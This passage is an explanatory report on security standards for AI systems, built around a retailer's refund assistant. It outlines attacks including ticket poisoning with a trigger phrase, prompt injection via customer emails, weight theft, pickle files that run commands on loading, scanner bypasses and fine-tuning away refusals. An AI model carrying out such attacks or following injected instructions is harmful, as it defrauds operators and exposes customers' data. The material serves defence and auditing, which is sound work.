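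3. An automated job copies the masked tickets to the training area. A manager authorises each copy, and the system logs it.
4. The training job runs without internet access. Model engineers start it and see its results but don't open the tickets.
5. Only the weights and the test results leave the training area.

The arrangement works because a model doesn't need a customer's real name to learn how to answer a complaint. The OWASP AI Exchange says that AI models typically don't need exact or human-readable data. It also warns that removing names is often not enough, since other details can identify a person. For example, a ticket about a wheelchair that someone in a small village returned twice in May may identify the customer without a name. Access to the masked tickets therefore stays restricted.

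The precautions under 8.33 include deleting live data from the test environment immediately after testing. Following this literally is a bad idea for training data, because if the retailer later suspects poisoning, it will need the exact tickets to find the planted ones and train a clean replacement. For a fraud-detection model, Sotiropoulos recommends keeping a backup of the latest clean dataset. The retailer can do the same by keeping one encrypted copy of the masked tickets and setting a fixed date to delete it.

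More seriously, the weights can carry data out of the training area. NCSC warns that attackers with access to a model may be able to reconstruct its training data. If the model has memorised a ticket, copying the weights to the live servers copies the ticket too, and none of the barriers between the areas stops it. The architect therefore gives the weights the same sensitivity rating as the tickets. Carefully masking sensitive details in the tickets before training protects them better than any later barrier.

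Separation would fail altogether if the assistant kept learning from incoming emails, because the live system would then contain training data, and fraudsters could write some of it. The architect therefore rules out automatic retraining. Engineers investigating a wrong refund can read the original email in the data-preparation area without copying it to their own machines.

### Controls 5.19 to 5.22: the model's supplier

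The retailer bought its model, so most of the training happened outside its control. The guidance on supplier agreements in ISO/IEC 27002 suggests asking for advance notice of changes and the right to refuse them. This right is especially valuable for a model because an update that improves the average reply may also change which emails can fool it. A retailer that holds its own copy of the weights can keep the old version, but one that uses a model over the internet needs the supplier to keep old versions available.

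A small shop can't dictate terms to a large AI company, but it can choose between companies. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, a chatbot's developers change suppliers because the old one refused a contract requiring encryption, data isolation and a ban on training with customers' data. Where an organisation can't impose requirements at all, ISO/IEC 27002 recommends compensating controls based on a risk assessment. The refund limit is a good compensating control because it works equally well with a badly secured supplier.

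The retailer also has to check that it received the right model. NCSC advises developers to publish cryptographic hashes or signatures as soon as training ends. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. OWASP points out that a model consists of several files, including its vocabulary, settings and the code that runs it, and that a change to any of them could be malicious, so the check has to cover them all. A matching hash shows only that nobody altered the files after the supplier computed it, so NCSC also recommends treating imported weights as untrusted code and opening them in isolation.

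### Controls 8.20 to 8.22: network segregation

ISO/IEC 27002 recommends dividing a large network into domains by trust, importance or sensitivity, and controlling traffic between them at a gateway. The architect lets the model's server connect only to the serving software, which can reach order lookup, the refund service and the mail gateway. Neither the model's server nor the serving software can connect to the internet, so the network blocks an attempt to send customer records to an outside website, even if the model follows an injected instruction to do so. The fraudster can still try to get the records into an email reply, so the restriction on order lookup remains necessary.

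The training area needs similar treatment because, as OWASP notes, outside software often runs inside the AI development environment, next to the sensitive data. A malicious text-processing library could read every ticket during training. If the area has no route to the internet and takes its libraries from an internal store of approved copies, the malicious library has nowhere to send the tickets.

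### Evidence for an auditor

Written policies are the weakest evidence for most of these controls. An auditor learns more by asking an engineer to try to request a refund of €51 or open the ticket archive from a developer's account, and observing the result.

| Control | Design decision | Evidence to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| 8.25 Life cycle | Prompts, documents and weights change only through the release pipeline | Change history of the live prompt, with author and reviewer |
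| 8.26 Requirements | Limits apply to ordinary code | Approved requirements, each linked to a test |
| 8.27 Architecture | Checks between model and tools; one instance per conversation | Written principles, data-flow diagram, design review |
| 8.28 Coding | Short checking code; tests for the masking script | The code for the limit; test coverage report |
| 8.29 Testing | Worst-case test without the model, measured rates with it | Test results, and pass marks dated before the run |
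| 8.30 Outsourcing | Contractor delivers scripts instead of data | Contract, threat model, code review |
| 8.31 Separation | Different areas for applications, data and training | Access list for each area; a refused login |
| 8.33 Test information | Masked, authorised and logged copies | Copying log, sample of masked tickets, deletion records |
| 5.19–5.22 Suppliers | Fixed model version; notice of changes | Contract, supplier evaluation, file hashes |
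| 8.20–8.22 Networks | Only listed connections | Firewall rules; a failed outbound connection |

### Specimen engineering principles

The retailer could satisfy control 8.27 for this assistant with the following eight principles, as long as its developers apply them and someone keeps them up to date.

1. Treat every email, ticket, retrieved document and model output as untrusted.
2. Enforce limits on money and data in ordinary code outside the model.
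3. Give each component only the tools and network connections on its approved list, and refuse everything else.
4. Let the serving software establish which customer is writing. The model cannot change that identity.
5. Keep real tickets in the data-preparation and training areas, and mask them before training.
6. Release new weights, prompts, documents and settings together, as one tested version that a second person has approved.
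7. If a check fails or the model is unavailable, pay nothing and pass the email to staff.
8. Record every requirement that the design does not meet, with the name of the person who accepts the risk. Review these principles every year and before adding a tool, a model or a source of data.

A reviewer could notice a team violating any of the first seven, which would not be true of "Security is everyone's responsibility."

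The retailer also needs an entry for each control in its Statement of Applicability. The entry for 8.31 might read:

- **Control:** 8.31, separation of development, test and production environments.
- **Included because:** it treats the risks of customer data leaking during training and of untested weights or prompts reaching customers.
- **Status:** implemented, with one exception.
- **Exception:** masked copies of real tickets enter the training area. Equivalent controls are restricted access, encryption, logging and no internet connection.
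- **Owner and evidence:** head of customer service; access lists, copying log and latest firewall test.

ISO/IEC 27001 requires less than this. An entry that read "Included to protect customer data; implemented" would meet the requirement, but readers would not learn from it that the development environment contained real customers' tickets.

### Guarding valuable weights

The retailer protects its weights mainly because they may contain customers' details. The developer of a leading AI model has far more to lose, because a thief would get the product of a very expensive training run and could retrain the copy to stop refusing dangerous requests. The same controls apply, but with much stricter settings.

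Limiting outbound network traffic can make a model's weights slower to steal because the files are so large. If the weights took up one terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 13 minutes over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second. If the developer limited all traffic leaving the protected network to one megabyte a second, the same theft would take more than 11 days, which would give the security team time to notice. That limit would still allow roughly 170,000 words of English text to leave the network each second. It has to apply to the combined traffic on every route out, and it doesn't prevent someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

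The developer also needs to limit the ways to reach the model's weights. It lists every copy of the weights, deletes those it doesn't need, and stores the rest in an isolated part of the network, as Sotiropoulos recommends for companies that sell access to their own models. Most employees can use the model through an interface that returns only its answers. Researchers who study the weights run their programs inside the isolated part of the network. This slows research, so a security team should expect constant requests for exceptions.

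Encryption on disk and in transit still leaves weights readable in memory while the model runs. Hardware-protected computation, usually called confidential computing, addresses this. The processor keeps the memory encrypted against other software on the machine, and can prove to a key server which program it is running before receiving the key. OWASP recommends using such features, where available, to hide training data and weights even from the engineers who work on the model. OWASP also reports that ISO/IEC standards don't yet cover the technique. ISO/IEC 27002 lists protection of data "while being processed" among possible application requirements, but doesn't explain how to achieve it.

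These measures protect the file, but an attacker may also be able to imitate a model by sending it large numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. To guard against this, the developer has to limit how many requests each customer can make and watch for unusual patterns.

How much protection is enough depends on the attacker. Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed a scale for this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and defined five security levels by the attackers each should withstand:

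- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals making opportunistic attempts.
- SL3: cybercrime groups and insiders.
- SL4: standard operations by leading state hacking organisations.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

The recommendations included keeping copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and using confidential computing.

AI companies later adopted parts of this approach. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's levels to recommend protections. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stricter security for a new model, including limits on outbound bandwidth and a requirement that two people authorise access to weights. It said the measures were meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, which is a lower standard than RAND's top two levels. These accounts come from the companies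 themselves, and outsiders can check little of them.

A developer at any of the five levels could in principle hold an ISO 27001 certificate, because each company sets its own acceptance criteria.

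## The case for security standards specific to AI

Under ISO/IEC 27001, each company decides which attacks to guard against and how much protection is enough. Supporters of AI-specific standards expect companies new to machine learning to get these decisions wrong, and want people who know the technology to write down better ones.

The main argument for AI-specific standards is that a learned system can fail even when every general control works. A programmer writes the rules of an ordinary program, but a model learns its rules from data, and general controls on data mostly check whether the person who changed a file had permission. Anyone can add a ticket to the retailer's archive by sending an email. A fraudster could open several accounts, return goods honestly for a year, and put the same odd phrase in every complaint. Each refund would be genuine, and each ticket would match a payment.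 The model could then learn that the phrase leads to refunds without anyone having broken an access rule.

### Gaps in the ISO controls

The OWASP AI Exchange prefers to extend ordinary security management, but it has also found gaps in the ISO/IEC standards by comparing them with its own list of measures. It marks data minimisation, short retention and the obfuscation of training data as "Not covered yet in ISO/IEC standards". It finds controls for human oversight of a model's behaviour in ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, but nothing on automated oversight. These notes predate ISO/IEC 27090, the AI security standard published in October 2026, and were a little too critical of the existing standards even before then.

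Data minimisation means removing fields and records that a system doesn't need. ISO/IEC 27002 already has a control on deleting information (8.10), and the privacy standard ISO/IEC 27701 covers limits on personal data, but neither provides a way to find out what data a model needs. The Exchange recommends using experiments to do this. If the assistant handles test tickets equally well after training without customers' order histories, the retailer can leave the histories out. Models often tolerate missing fields better than conventional software does, so a developer can remove more data.

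Control 8.11 covers data masking, which the retailer already uses for names and card numbers, but not methods that hide individuals during training itself. The Exchange describes one such method, called PATE, in which the retailer would split 200,000 tickets into 100 sets of 2,000 and train a separate "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on whether a new ticket deserves a refund, software adds random noise to the count, and a "student" model learns only from the noisy results. Any one ticket can change at most one of the 100 votes, and the noise helps hide a change that small. The retailer would need to add enough noise to keep private details from leaking, but not so much that the student becomes inaccurate.

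Automated oversight means software that monitors a model's actions and can stop or report them. One of the Exchange's examples is keeping a car's boot shut while the car is moving, even if the driver seems to ask for it to be opened. ISO/IEC 27002 comes close to this when it recommends checking that a complex algorithm's output lies within safe bounds, but such a check covers only one output at a time. An assistant that paid forty refunds of €49 in an hour would stay within both of the retailer's limits, though a person watching would want to know why it had paid so many.

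The 2026 documents only partly close these gaps. ISO/IEC 27090 covers attacks that recover training data from a model. Minimisation and obfuscation make these attacks less rewarding, but neither measure has its own main clause in the standard. ISO/IEC 27091, a companion standard on AI privacy that the Exchange expected in 2026, would be a more natural place for them. The draft European standard prEN 18282 does more for automated oversight, because its definition of detection includes monitoring a system for deviations from expected operation. That definition covers attacks, but not errors a model makes when it is not under attack.

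### Guidance from governments

Governments published AI-specific guidance well before the standards bodies did. Agencies from 18 countries put their names to the guidelines that NCSC issued in November 2023, and contributors included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The guidelines cover a system's design, development, deployment and operation. Under the guidelines, providers should be confident at the design stage that AI is the right tool for the task, and should consider whether a simpler, more transparent model would be better. They should also take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain, who rarely know enough about a model to judge its risks.

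The guidelines are voluntary, and much of their wording would be hard to audit. For example, providers should apply "appropriate restrictions" to the actions an AI component can trigger, but they can decide for themselves what is appropriate.

The British government published a voluntary code of practice in January 2025, with 13 principles that separate requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification on the code and then a full European standard, EN 304 223. Like the code, the standard covers the disposal of data and models at the end of a system's life. It also requires developers who train on public data to document where they got it, because they will probably discover any data poisoning only after training, if at all. Companies can assess themselves against EN 304 223, but meeting it creates no presumption of conformity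 with the EU AI Act, because the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for that purpose.

The US standards agency NIST published *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* in July 2024. It is a profile, meaning a set of additions to NIST's general framework for secure software development. The additions include analysing training data for signs of poisoning before using it and tracking where it came from. In August 2025 NIST also proposed control overlays for AI, which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular uses, such as fine-tuning a predictive model or running a single agent. The profile is voluntary, but the overlays could have more influence because federal agencies already have to use the catalogue.

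### ISO/IEC 42001 and AI management

Companies can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, which plays roughly the same role for AI governance as ISO/IEC 27001 does for information security. According to AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001*, an anonymous online guide, the standard has 38 controls in its Annex A and leaves technical security controls to ISO 27001. The OWASP AI Exchange says ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't discuss how to train models, trace data or track model versions.

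A certificate would therefore show that the retailer had assigned responsibility for its assistant and considered the effects on customers, but it would reveal little about whether a poisoned ticket could reach the training run.

### ISO/IEC 27090

ISO/IEC 27090, published on 14 October 2026, is the international standard on attacks against AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2026). It is for organisations of any size that develop or use AI, and it aims to explain the consequences of AI-specific threats and how to detect and mitigate them. It offers guidance and sets no requirements. The draft released for comment in April 2025 was only 46 pages long (ISO/IEC, 2025).

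ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a commentary on the standard, reports that it covers at least a dozen threats. They include:

- poisoning of data or models
- evasion, in which an attacker crafts inputs that mislead the model
- membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in the training data
- model inversion, which reconstructs training data from the model
- model stealing
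- prompt injection, and output injection, in which the model's output carries an attack into another system

Each threat gets about a page covering what it is, its possible consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it. Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 has no list of AI attacks, so risk assessors at a company that already follows the standard can use this one to check their own.

Another clause covers mitigations and how they interact with threats and with each other. This is useful because AI security measures often interfere with each other. If the retailer masks its tickets thoroughly, it protects customers but makes a planted ticket harder to trace to its sender. If it logs every email to detect attacks, it creates a second store of private messages to protect.

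Annex A of the standard maps attacks to assets and to stages of the life cycle, so an engineer responsible for the ticket archive can look up the attacks relevant to it. Annex C covers federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data.

ISO/IEC 27090 supplements conventional security rather than replacing it. It has a clause on applying information security to AI systems and an annex on AI-specific versions of conventional attacks, and ISO describes established cybersecurity practices as "essential" in its summary of the standard. The retailer would use it alongside its existing controls.

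ISO27001security's best criticism is about the standard's emphasis on detection. It suggests that the standard may imply that controls cannot respond to undetected attacks, and points out that passive, general-purpose controls don't depend on detection. The refund limit, for example, works even when nobody at the retailer suspects anything. A reader who works through the standard by asking how to detect each threat could add a dozen alarms without limiting how much the assistant can pay out.

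### prEN 18282 and Article 15(5) of the AI Act

The draft European standard, CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), is more ambitious. It is meant to help providers of high-risk AI systems comply with Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. The article calls, where appropriate, for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" five kinds of problem: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The draft follows the same structure, with a subclause for each problem and separate headings in each subclause for the five kinds of measure.

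The draft uses "control" more narrowly than ISO/IEC 27001, where a control is any security measure. In the draft, it means a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences of an attack over time. A filter that blocks suspicious emails would be prevention or detection, while the refund limit would be control. A provider that follows the draft therefore has to think about limiting damage as well as stopping attacks.

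Before choosing measures, the provider describes the system's circumstances and assets, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, and determines which risks are relevant. It then tests the measures and documents the results. The testing clause has separate subclauses for poisoning resistance, adversarial inputs, confidentiality, exploitation of the model and red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker. One subclause covers assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, which can change the result. An assistant that resists a tester who can only send emails may fail within minutes against a tester who has a copy of its weights and can try thousands of variations in private.

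The draft standard prEN 18282 only partly addresses the complaint that companies can set their own pass marks under ISO/IEC 27001. Its scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, and its testing clause ends with acceptance criteria. But it doesn't establish a separate risk management system, and its results feed into the provider's overall one, where providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk under prEN 18228. A provider can also use an alternative to a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" and justify it in the technical documentation. So prEN 18282 would do a good deal to settle which attacks a provider must consider, but less to settle how much protection is enough.

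It is also still a draft. CEN and CENELEC submitted it for public comment in May 2026, and the German consultation ran until 15 July (DIN, 2026). CEN and CENELEC list 12 January 2027 as the publication date. Like prEN 18228, it will have legal effect only once the EU has cited it in the Official Journal. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported on 2 December that EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to be cited there.

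### Data poisoning in the three documents

Suppose a developer at the retailer wants to know what to do about poisoned tickets. None of the controls in ISO/IEC 27002 mentions data poisoning, so she has to piece together a defence from the ones on access, change management, logging, backups and suppliers. These would help her stop outsiders from editing the archive, record which contractor changed a ticket, and keep an earlier copy. But they would not prompt her to ask what customers themselves can write into the archive.

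ISO/IEC 27090 lists the attack by name, describes its consequences and some ways to detect and mitigate it, and includes an annex that links attacks to the assets they affect. From this she knows what to look for, but she still has to decide how much detection and mitigation is enough.

The draft prEN 18282 starts from a wider definition of data poisoning, which includes tampering with data that a system uses or retrieves while it is running. On that definition, a false sentence in the retailer's returns policy page is poisoning too, although the model never trains on it. The draft then asks for five kinds of measure. For the ticket archive, they might be:

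- Prevent: accept only tickets that match a payment record, and limit how many can come from one customer or address.
- Detect: search the archive for unusual phrases that nearly always occur in tickets with refunds.
- Respond: take the suspect model out of service and have staff answer emails.
- Resolve: remove the planted tickets and retrain from a clean copy.
- Control: keep the refund limits in place throughout, whether or not anyone has noticed an attack.

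The limit on tickets per customer would hinder the patient fraudster with several accounts, and the phrase search might catch him. Neither is certain to work, so the refund limits still matter.

To test resistance to poisoning, she could plant 250 fake tickets in the archive before a trial training run. Suppose the checks catch 240. She trains a trial model with the other ten still in the archive, then sends it emails with and without the planted phrase. If the phrase makes refunds more likely, ten tickets are enough to poison the model and the checks have to improve. If it makes no difference, she knows only that these ten tickets failed, and a cleverer fraudster's tickets might still work.

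### Drafting time

Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and took four years. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* cites it as an example of how slow ISO's processes are. The thinking in prEN 18282 may also be dated. It gives data poisoning about two pages but covers threats to generative models together in about one, with no separate headings for the five kinds of measure. Yet one of those threats, prompt injection, is the easiest attack for a fraudster, who only has to write an email.

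Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that late standards were one reason for postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and that the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready. If prEN 18282 appears on schedule, providers of the first group of systems will have less than eleven months to apply it.

The standards bodies are trying to work faster. CEN and CENELEC can now skip the formal vote on an AI standard if the public consultation has a positive result, an exceptional measure they describe as temporary (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). They then leave any comments from the consultation for the next version, so a mistake that reviewers have already spotted could be published and stay in force for years. In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time for a European standard from about six years to four. Under the proposal,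 which Parliament and the Council still have to consider, companies could also use some intermediate results to demonstrate conformity before a standard is complete (Prompt Media, *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului*, 2026). In November the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission for more openness about how the AI standards are written (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

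Supporters can answer that kinds of attack change more slowly than the techniques used to carry them out. Researchers knew about poisoning, evasion and model theft long before ChatGPT, and a standard can name these attacks and leave the latest methods to catalogues that volunteers update every month. This answer works for poisoning but is less convincing for agents, where the danger often comes from a new tool that nobody had connected to a model when work on the standard began.

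### Overlap with existing standards

A European provider could easily end up reading ISO/IEC 27001, 27002, 27090 and 42001, EN 304 223, and separate European standards for risk, quality and cybersecurity. Many call for an asset inventory and a threat assessment. A small company might spend more time matching the documents to each other than securing its systems.

The draft standard prEN 18282 is meant to limit this. It covers only AI-specific security and leaves servers, networks and other conventional matters to existing standards. One of its annexes recommends including AI in the company's information security management system, as supporters of extending ISO 27001 want. The founder of the OWASP AI Exchange is a co-editor of the draft. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both want a single security programme, but they differ over whether its AI content should come from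 a dedicated standard or from whatever guidance the company chooses.

Because prEN 18282 has a narrow scope, a provider that treated it as its whole security programme could test its model thoroughly against poisoned data and still leave the refund service open to an ordinary break-in.

### Attacks and design flaws

ISO27001security also objects that ISO/IEC 27090 is mainly about deliberate attacks by capable adversaries and largely leaves out insider threats, design flaws, bugs and power failures. For example, if a customer writes "I don't want a refund, I want the right size" and the retailer's assistant issues a refund anyway, the retailer loses money without any attack, and the standard offers little help.

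The European draft goes further by including model flaws, which it defines as weaknesses in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation. But the definition covers only weaknesses that someone exploits, in keeping with a legal duty about unauthorised third parties. Other parts of the AI Act cover accuracy and robustness against errors, so a provider of a high-risk system can't ignore mistakes that no attacker caused. Those rules don't apply to the retailer's assistant, so the retailer could follow every security standard discussed here and still overlook such mistakes.

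A list organised by attack also tends to produce a separate measure for each attack, even where one change would deal with several. For example, removing the assistant's refund tool prevents it from making wrongful payments, whether the cause is poisoning, injection or misreading. ISO27001security makes a related point in *AI security standard at FDIS*, ranking the decision whether to use AI at least as high as technical controls.

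### Guidance without certificates

ISO/IEC 27090 contains only guidance, so customers will struggle to tell how closely a supplier that claims to follow it has done so. ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable AI standard, covers little technical security. Neither standard alone can give buyers proof that a model's maker has dealt with poisoning.

A retailer can combine standards by adopting measures from ISO/IEC 27090 and listing them in its Statement of Applicability under ISO/IEC 27001. Its auditor can then check whether the measures are in place. A buyer who asks to see the statement will learn more from it than from the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate.

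In Europe, prEN 18282 could eventually give providers stronger evidence, because complying with a cited standard has legal effect. But for most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without an independent inspection.

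## The case for removing hazards before deployment

Buyers don't need certified protection against a hazard that a system doesn't contain. If a weights file can't hold a program, nobody has to prove that a scanner would have found one. Advocates of removing hazards first want developers to look for things to leave out of a system, as Kletz did with chemical plants, and to add safeguards only for the hazards that remain.

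Developers can remove some hazards with almost no downside, for example by changing a file format. Removing others makes a model less accurate or less knowledgeable. The most ambitious proposals would change the kind of AI that developers build.

### Why loading a model file can run a program

An engineer at the retailer downloads a model from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and opens the weights file. If the file is in Python's pickle format, opening it can run any code its maker put in it.

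Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out as it loads the file. One instruction imports a function by name, and another calls that function with values from the file. In a harmless model file, these instructions might call a function that arranges numbers in a table. An attacker can use the same two instructions to import the function that sends commands to the operating system and call it with a command that copies the passwords of the engineer who loads the file.

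The command runs with the engineer's permissions before the model answers any emails, so testing the model's replies comes too late to stop it. The model may also work perfectly afterwards, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to remove this ability. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), a safetensors file has a header that describes the tables of numbers in the file, followed by the numbers themselves. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so an attacker has nowhere to put the command. PyTorch's *Safetensors* explains that the header can't exceed 100 MB, which keeps a malformed file from using up the computer's memory. Programmers similarly remove a whole class of bugs when they choose a memory-safe language.

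Safetensors is now the default format on Hugging Face, but it protects only the loading of weights. Poisoned weights are just numbers, so a safetensors file can store them, and a publisher can still supply malicious Python code alongside the file. Converting old pickle files is also risky. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), a security firm's review of the safetensors library, lists a flaw in the conversion utility for PyTorch files that allowed arbitrary code to run. Engineers who have to convert a pickle file should do it on an isolated machine.

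### Why scanning pickle files is weaker

Pickle is still common, though apparently less so among new models. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle models in 44.9 per cent of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3 per cent of 10,023 popular repositories that appeared between July 2025 and June 2026. The second sample excludes older models, which stay popular for years, so the two figures don't show that overall use fell by that much. Even in the newer sample, the publishers of pickle files included OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, and one file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

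Many companies scan pickle files before loading them. A scanner reads a file's instructions without carrying them out and looks for functions that could do harm. Scanning adds a safeguard but leaves the hazard in place, because the format still allows a file to run harmful code when it is loaded.

Scanners can miss malicious files. *PyTorch Users at Risk*, published by the security company JFrog in December 2025, announced three critical flaws in PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses. According to the official record of one flaw, NVD's *CVE-2025-10155 Detail*, an attacker could get past the check by giving an ordinary pickle file an extension associated with PyTorch. Qin and colleagues tried three scanners on seven files whose packaging hid the dangerous part from scanners but not from the software that loads models. None of the scanners could analyse any of the seven files.

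Scanners also raise false alarms, because harmless models sometimes use the same functions as attackers. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan flagged 177 of the 697 harmless models it scanned, or about 25 per cent. At that rate, a company that scanned 1,000 models, one of them malicious, would get about 250 false alarms and at most one real one, and its engineers would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

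A scanner may also fail to reach a verdict. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested three scanners on 135 groups of synthetic files, each known to be harmless or malicious. ModelScan was right every time it gave a verdict, but it gave one for only 67 groups and failed to finish on 48 of the 70 malicious ones. ModelAudit caught all 70 but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless groups. Lan and colleagues point out that such warnings can be reasonable, since the harmless files contained constructs that could run code. But the warnings then mostly indicate that a file is a pickle, whether or not it is malicious.

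Qin and colleagues built a better scanner, DITTO, which traces how a file would use each suspicious function and asks a language model whether the use looks legitimate. It caught all 92 malicious models in their tests and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of the harmless ones. With only 92 models, though, a scanner that missed 1 per cent of attacks would still have about a 40 per cent chance of catching them all. The language model also reads text from the suspect file, so an attacker could try prompt injection on it.

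A restricted loader is safer than a scanner because it refuses every function that isn't on an approved list. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, has made its restricted loader the default. Kellas and colleagues found that this loader could not load at least one model in 15.4 per cent of the pickle-only repositories they sampled, and that the makers of one popular language library had switched it off to keep their own models working. Engineers who use safetensors don't need an approved list.

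### Data the model never sees

The OWASP AI Exchange's reason for data minimisation, "we cannot leak what isn't there in the first place", is almost the title of Kletz's lecture. Engineers experiment to find which fields a model can do without, and they have to interpret the results carefully.

Suppose the retailer's assistant agrees with experienced staff on 97.0 per cent of test tickets when trained with addresses, and on 96.9 per cent when trained without them. The engineers can probably remove the addresses, but they should also check unusual cases separately, because an average can hide them. Addresses might matter a great deal in the few tickets from islands where the courier doesn't deliver.

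Facts about individual customers rarely need to be in a model's weights. A retailer's AI assistant can learn from old tickets how to answer a complaint about a late parcel, and look up the parcel itself when a customer writes. If the customer later asks the retailer to delete her details, an engineer can delete them from a database, whereas removing them from the weights would usually mean retraining the model.

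The Exchange suggests keeping some identifiers outside the training set so the retailer can find a customer's tickets when she asks to have them removed. It also recommends updating the training set whenever someone corrects or deletes the original record. Minimisation also applies to logs, which are easy to forget because nobody trains on them.

### Differentially private training

Minimisation and masking both depend on someone recognising which details are sensitive. That person may not realise that a ticket mentioning a wheelchair identifies a customer in a small village. Differentially private training limits what a model can learn from any one example, whether or not anyone has noticed that the example is sensitive.

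Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one example. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

S could be the set of all models that would reproduce the wheelchair ticket. Epsilon (ε) limits how much including the ticket in the training data can multiply the chance that training produces one of these models, and delta (δ) is a small extra allowance. Lower values mean more privacy.

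In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe how Google used this method to train a language model with a billion weights from scratch. They guarantee an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² is about 7.4, an outcome that has a one in a million chance if a particular example is left out of the training data has a chance of at most about 7.4 in a million if the example is included.

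The training procedure adds two steps, clipping and noise, to the usual ones:

1. For each example in a batch, the software computes a gradient, which is the change to the weights that would most improve the model's predictions on that example.
2. If the gradient is longer than a fixed limit, the software shortens it to the limit. This is called clipping.
3. It adds the clipped gradients together and adds random noise in proportion to the limit.
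4. It divides the total by the batch size and uses the result to update the weights.

Without clipping, an unusual ticket could have a gradient 40 times as long as the limit, and hiding it would take much more noise. Clipping shortens the gradient to the limit, so the ticket counts no more than any other. The software adds noise once per batch, so the noise has less effect in a larger batch. Google's batches averaged about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). The retailer has only 200,000 tickets in total, so it would have to accept noisier training or a weaker guarantee.

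Privacy has a cost in accuracy. The table gives scores in per cent on three standard tests.

| Test | VaultGemma (private) | Gemma 3 (not private) | GPT-2 (not private, 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 comes from Gemma 3's newer design rather than from privacy. Still, Sinha and colleagues themselves describe private models as about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier.

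In return, the model didn't seem to memorise its training data. The team took about a million training samples, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It never did, even approximately, whereas every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had memorised some text.

Differentially private training can also make a model state more falsehoods. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products that were new to it, and had it write articles on the same subjects. An automated check found support for 37.7 per cent of the model's claims about AI when it was fine-tuned without differential privacy, and 31.6 per cent when it was fine-tuned with an ε of 8. The figure for the original model, before fine-tuning,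 was 32.9 per cent. The private model made things up rather than only leaving out what it had failed to learn. A fact had to recur several times in the training data before a private model learned it.

An assistant trained this way would probably learn the retailer's general returns policy, which appears in thousands of tickets, but might invent the returns rule for a discontinued kettle. It should look up such rules instead.

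The guarantee also depends on what counts as one example. Google's guarantee protects each sequence, but some documents appeared in the training data up to seven times. For seven copies, the standard bound weakens from e² to e¹⁴, which is more than a million and provides almost no protection. The retailer would have the same problem with a customer who had written seven times, unless it treated all her tickets as one example. With data poisoning, the bound similarly limits what the model can learn from one planted ticket, but is little help against several hundred. Careful masking and lookup are probably a better choice for a shop. A hospital that has to train on patients' notes has more reason to use the guarantee.

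### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Some information is dangerous because of what a reader could do with it, even if it identifies nobody. AI companies usually train a model to refuse questions about biological weapons, but this leaves the knowledge in the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing, and a developer that has published the weights can't recall them.

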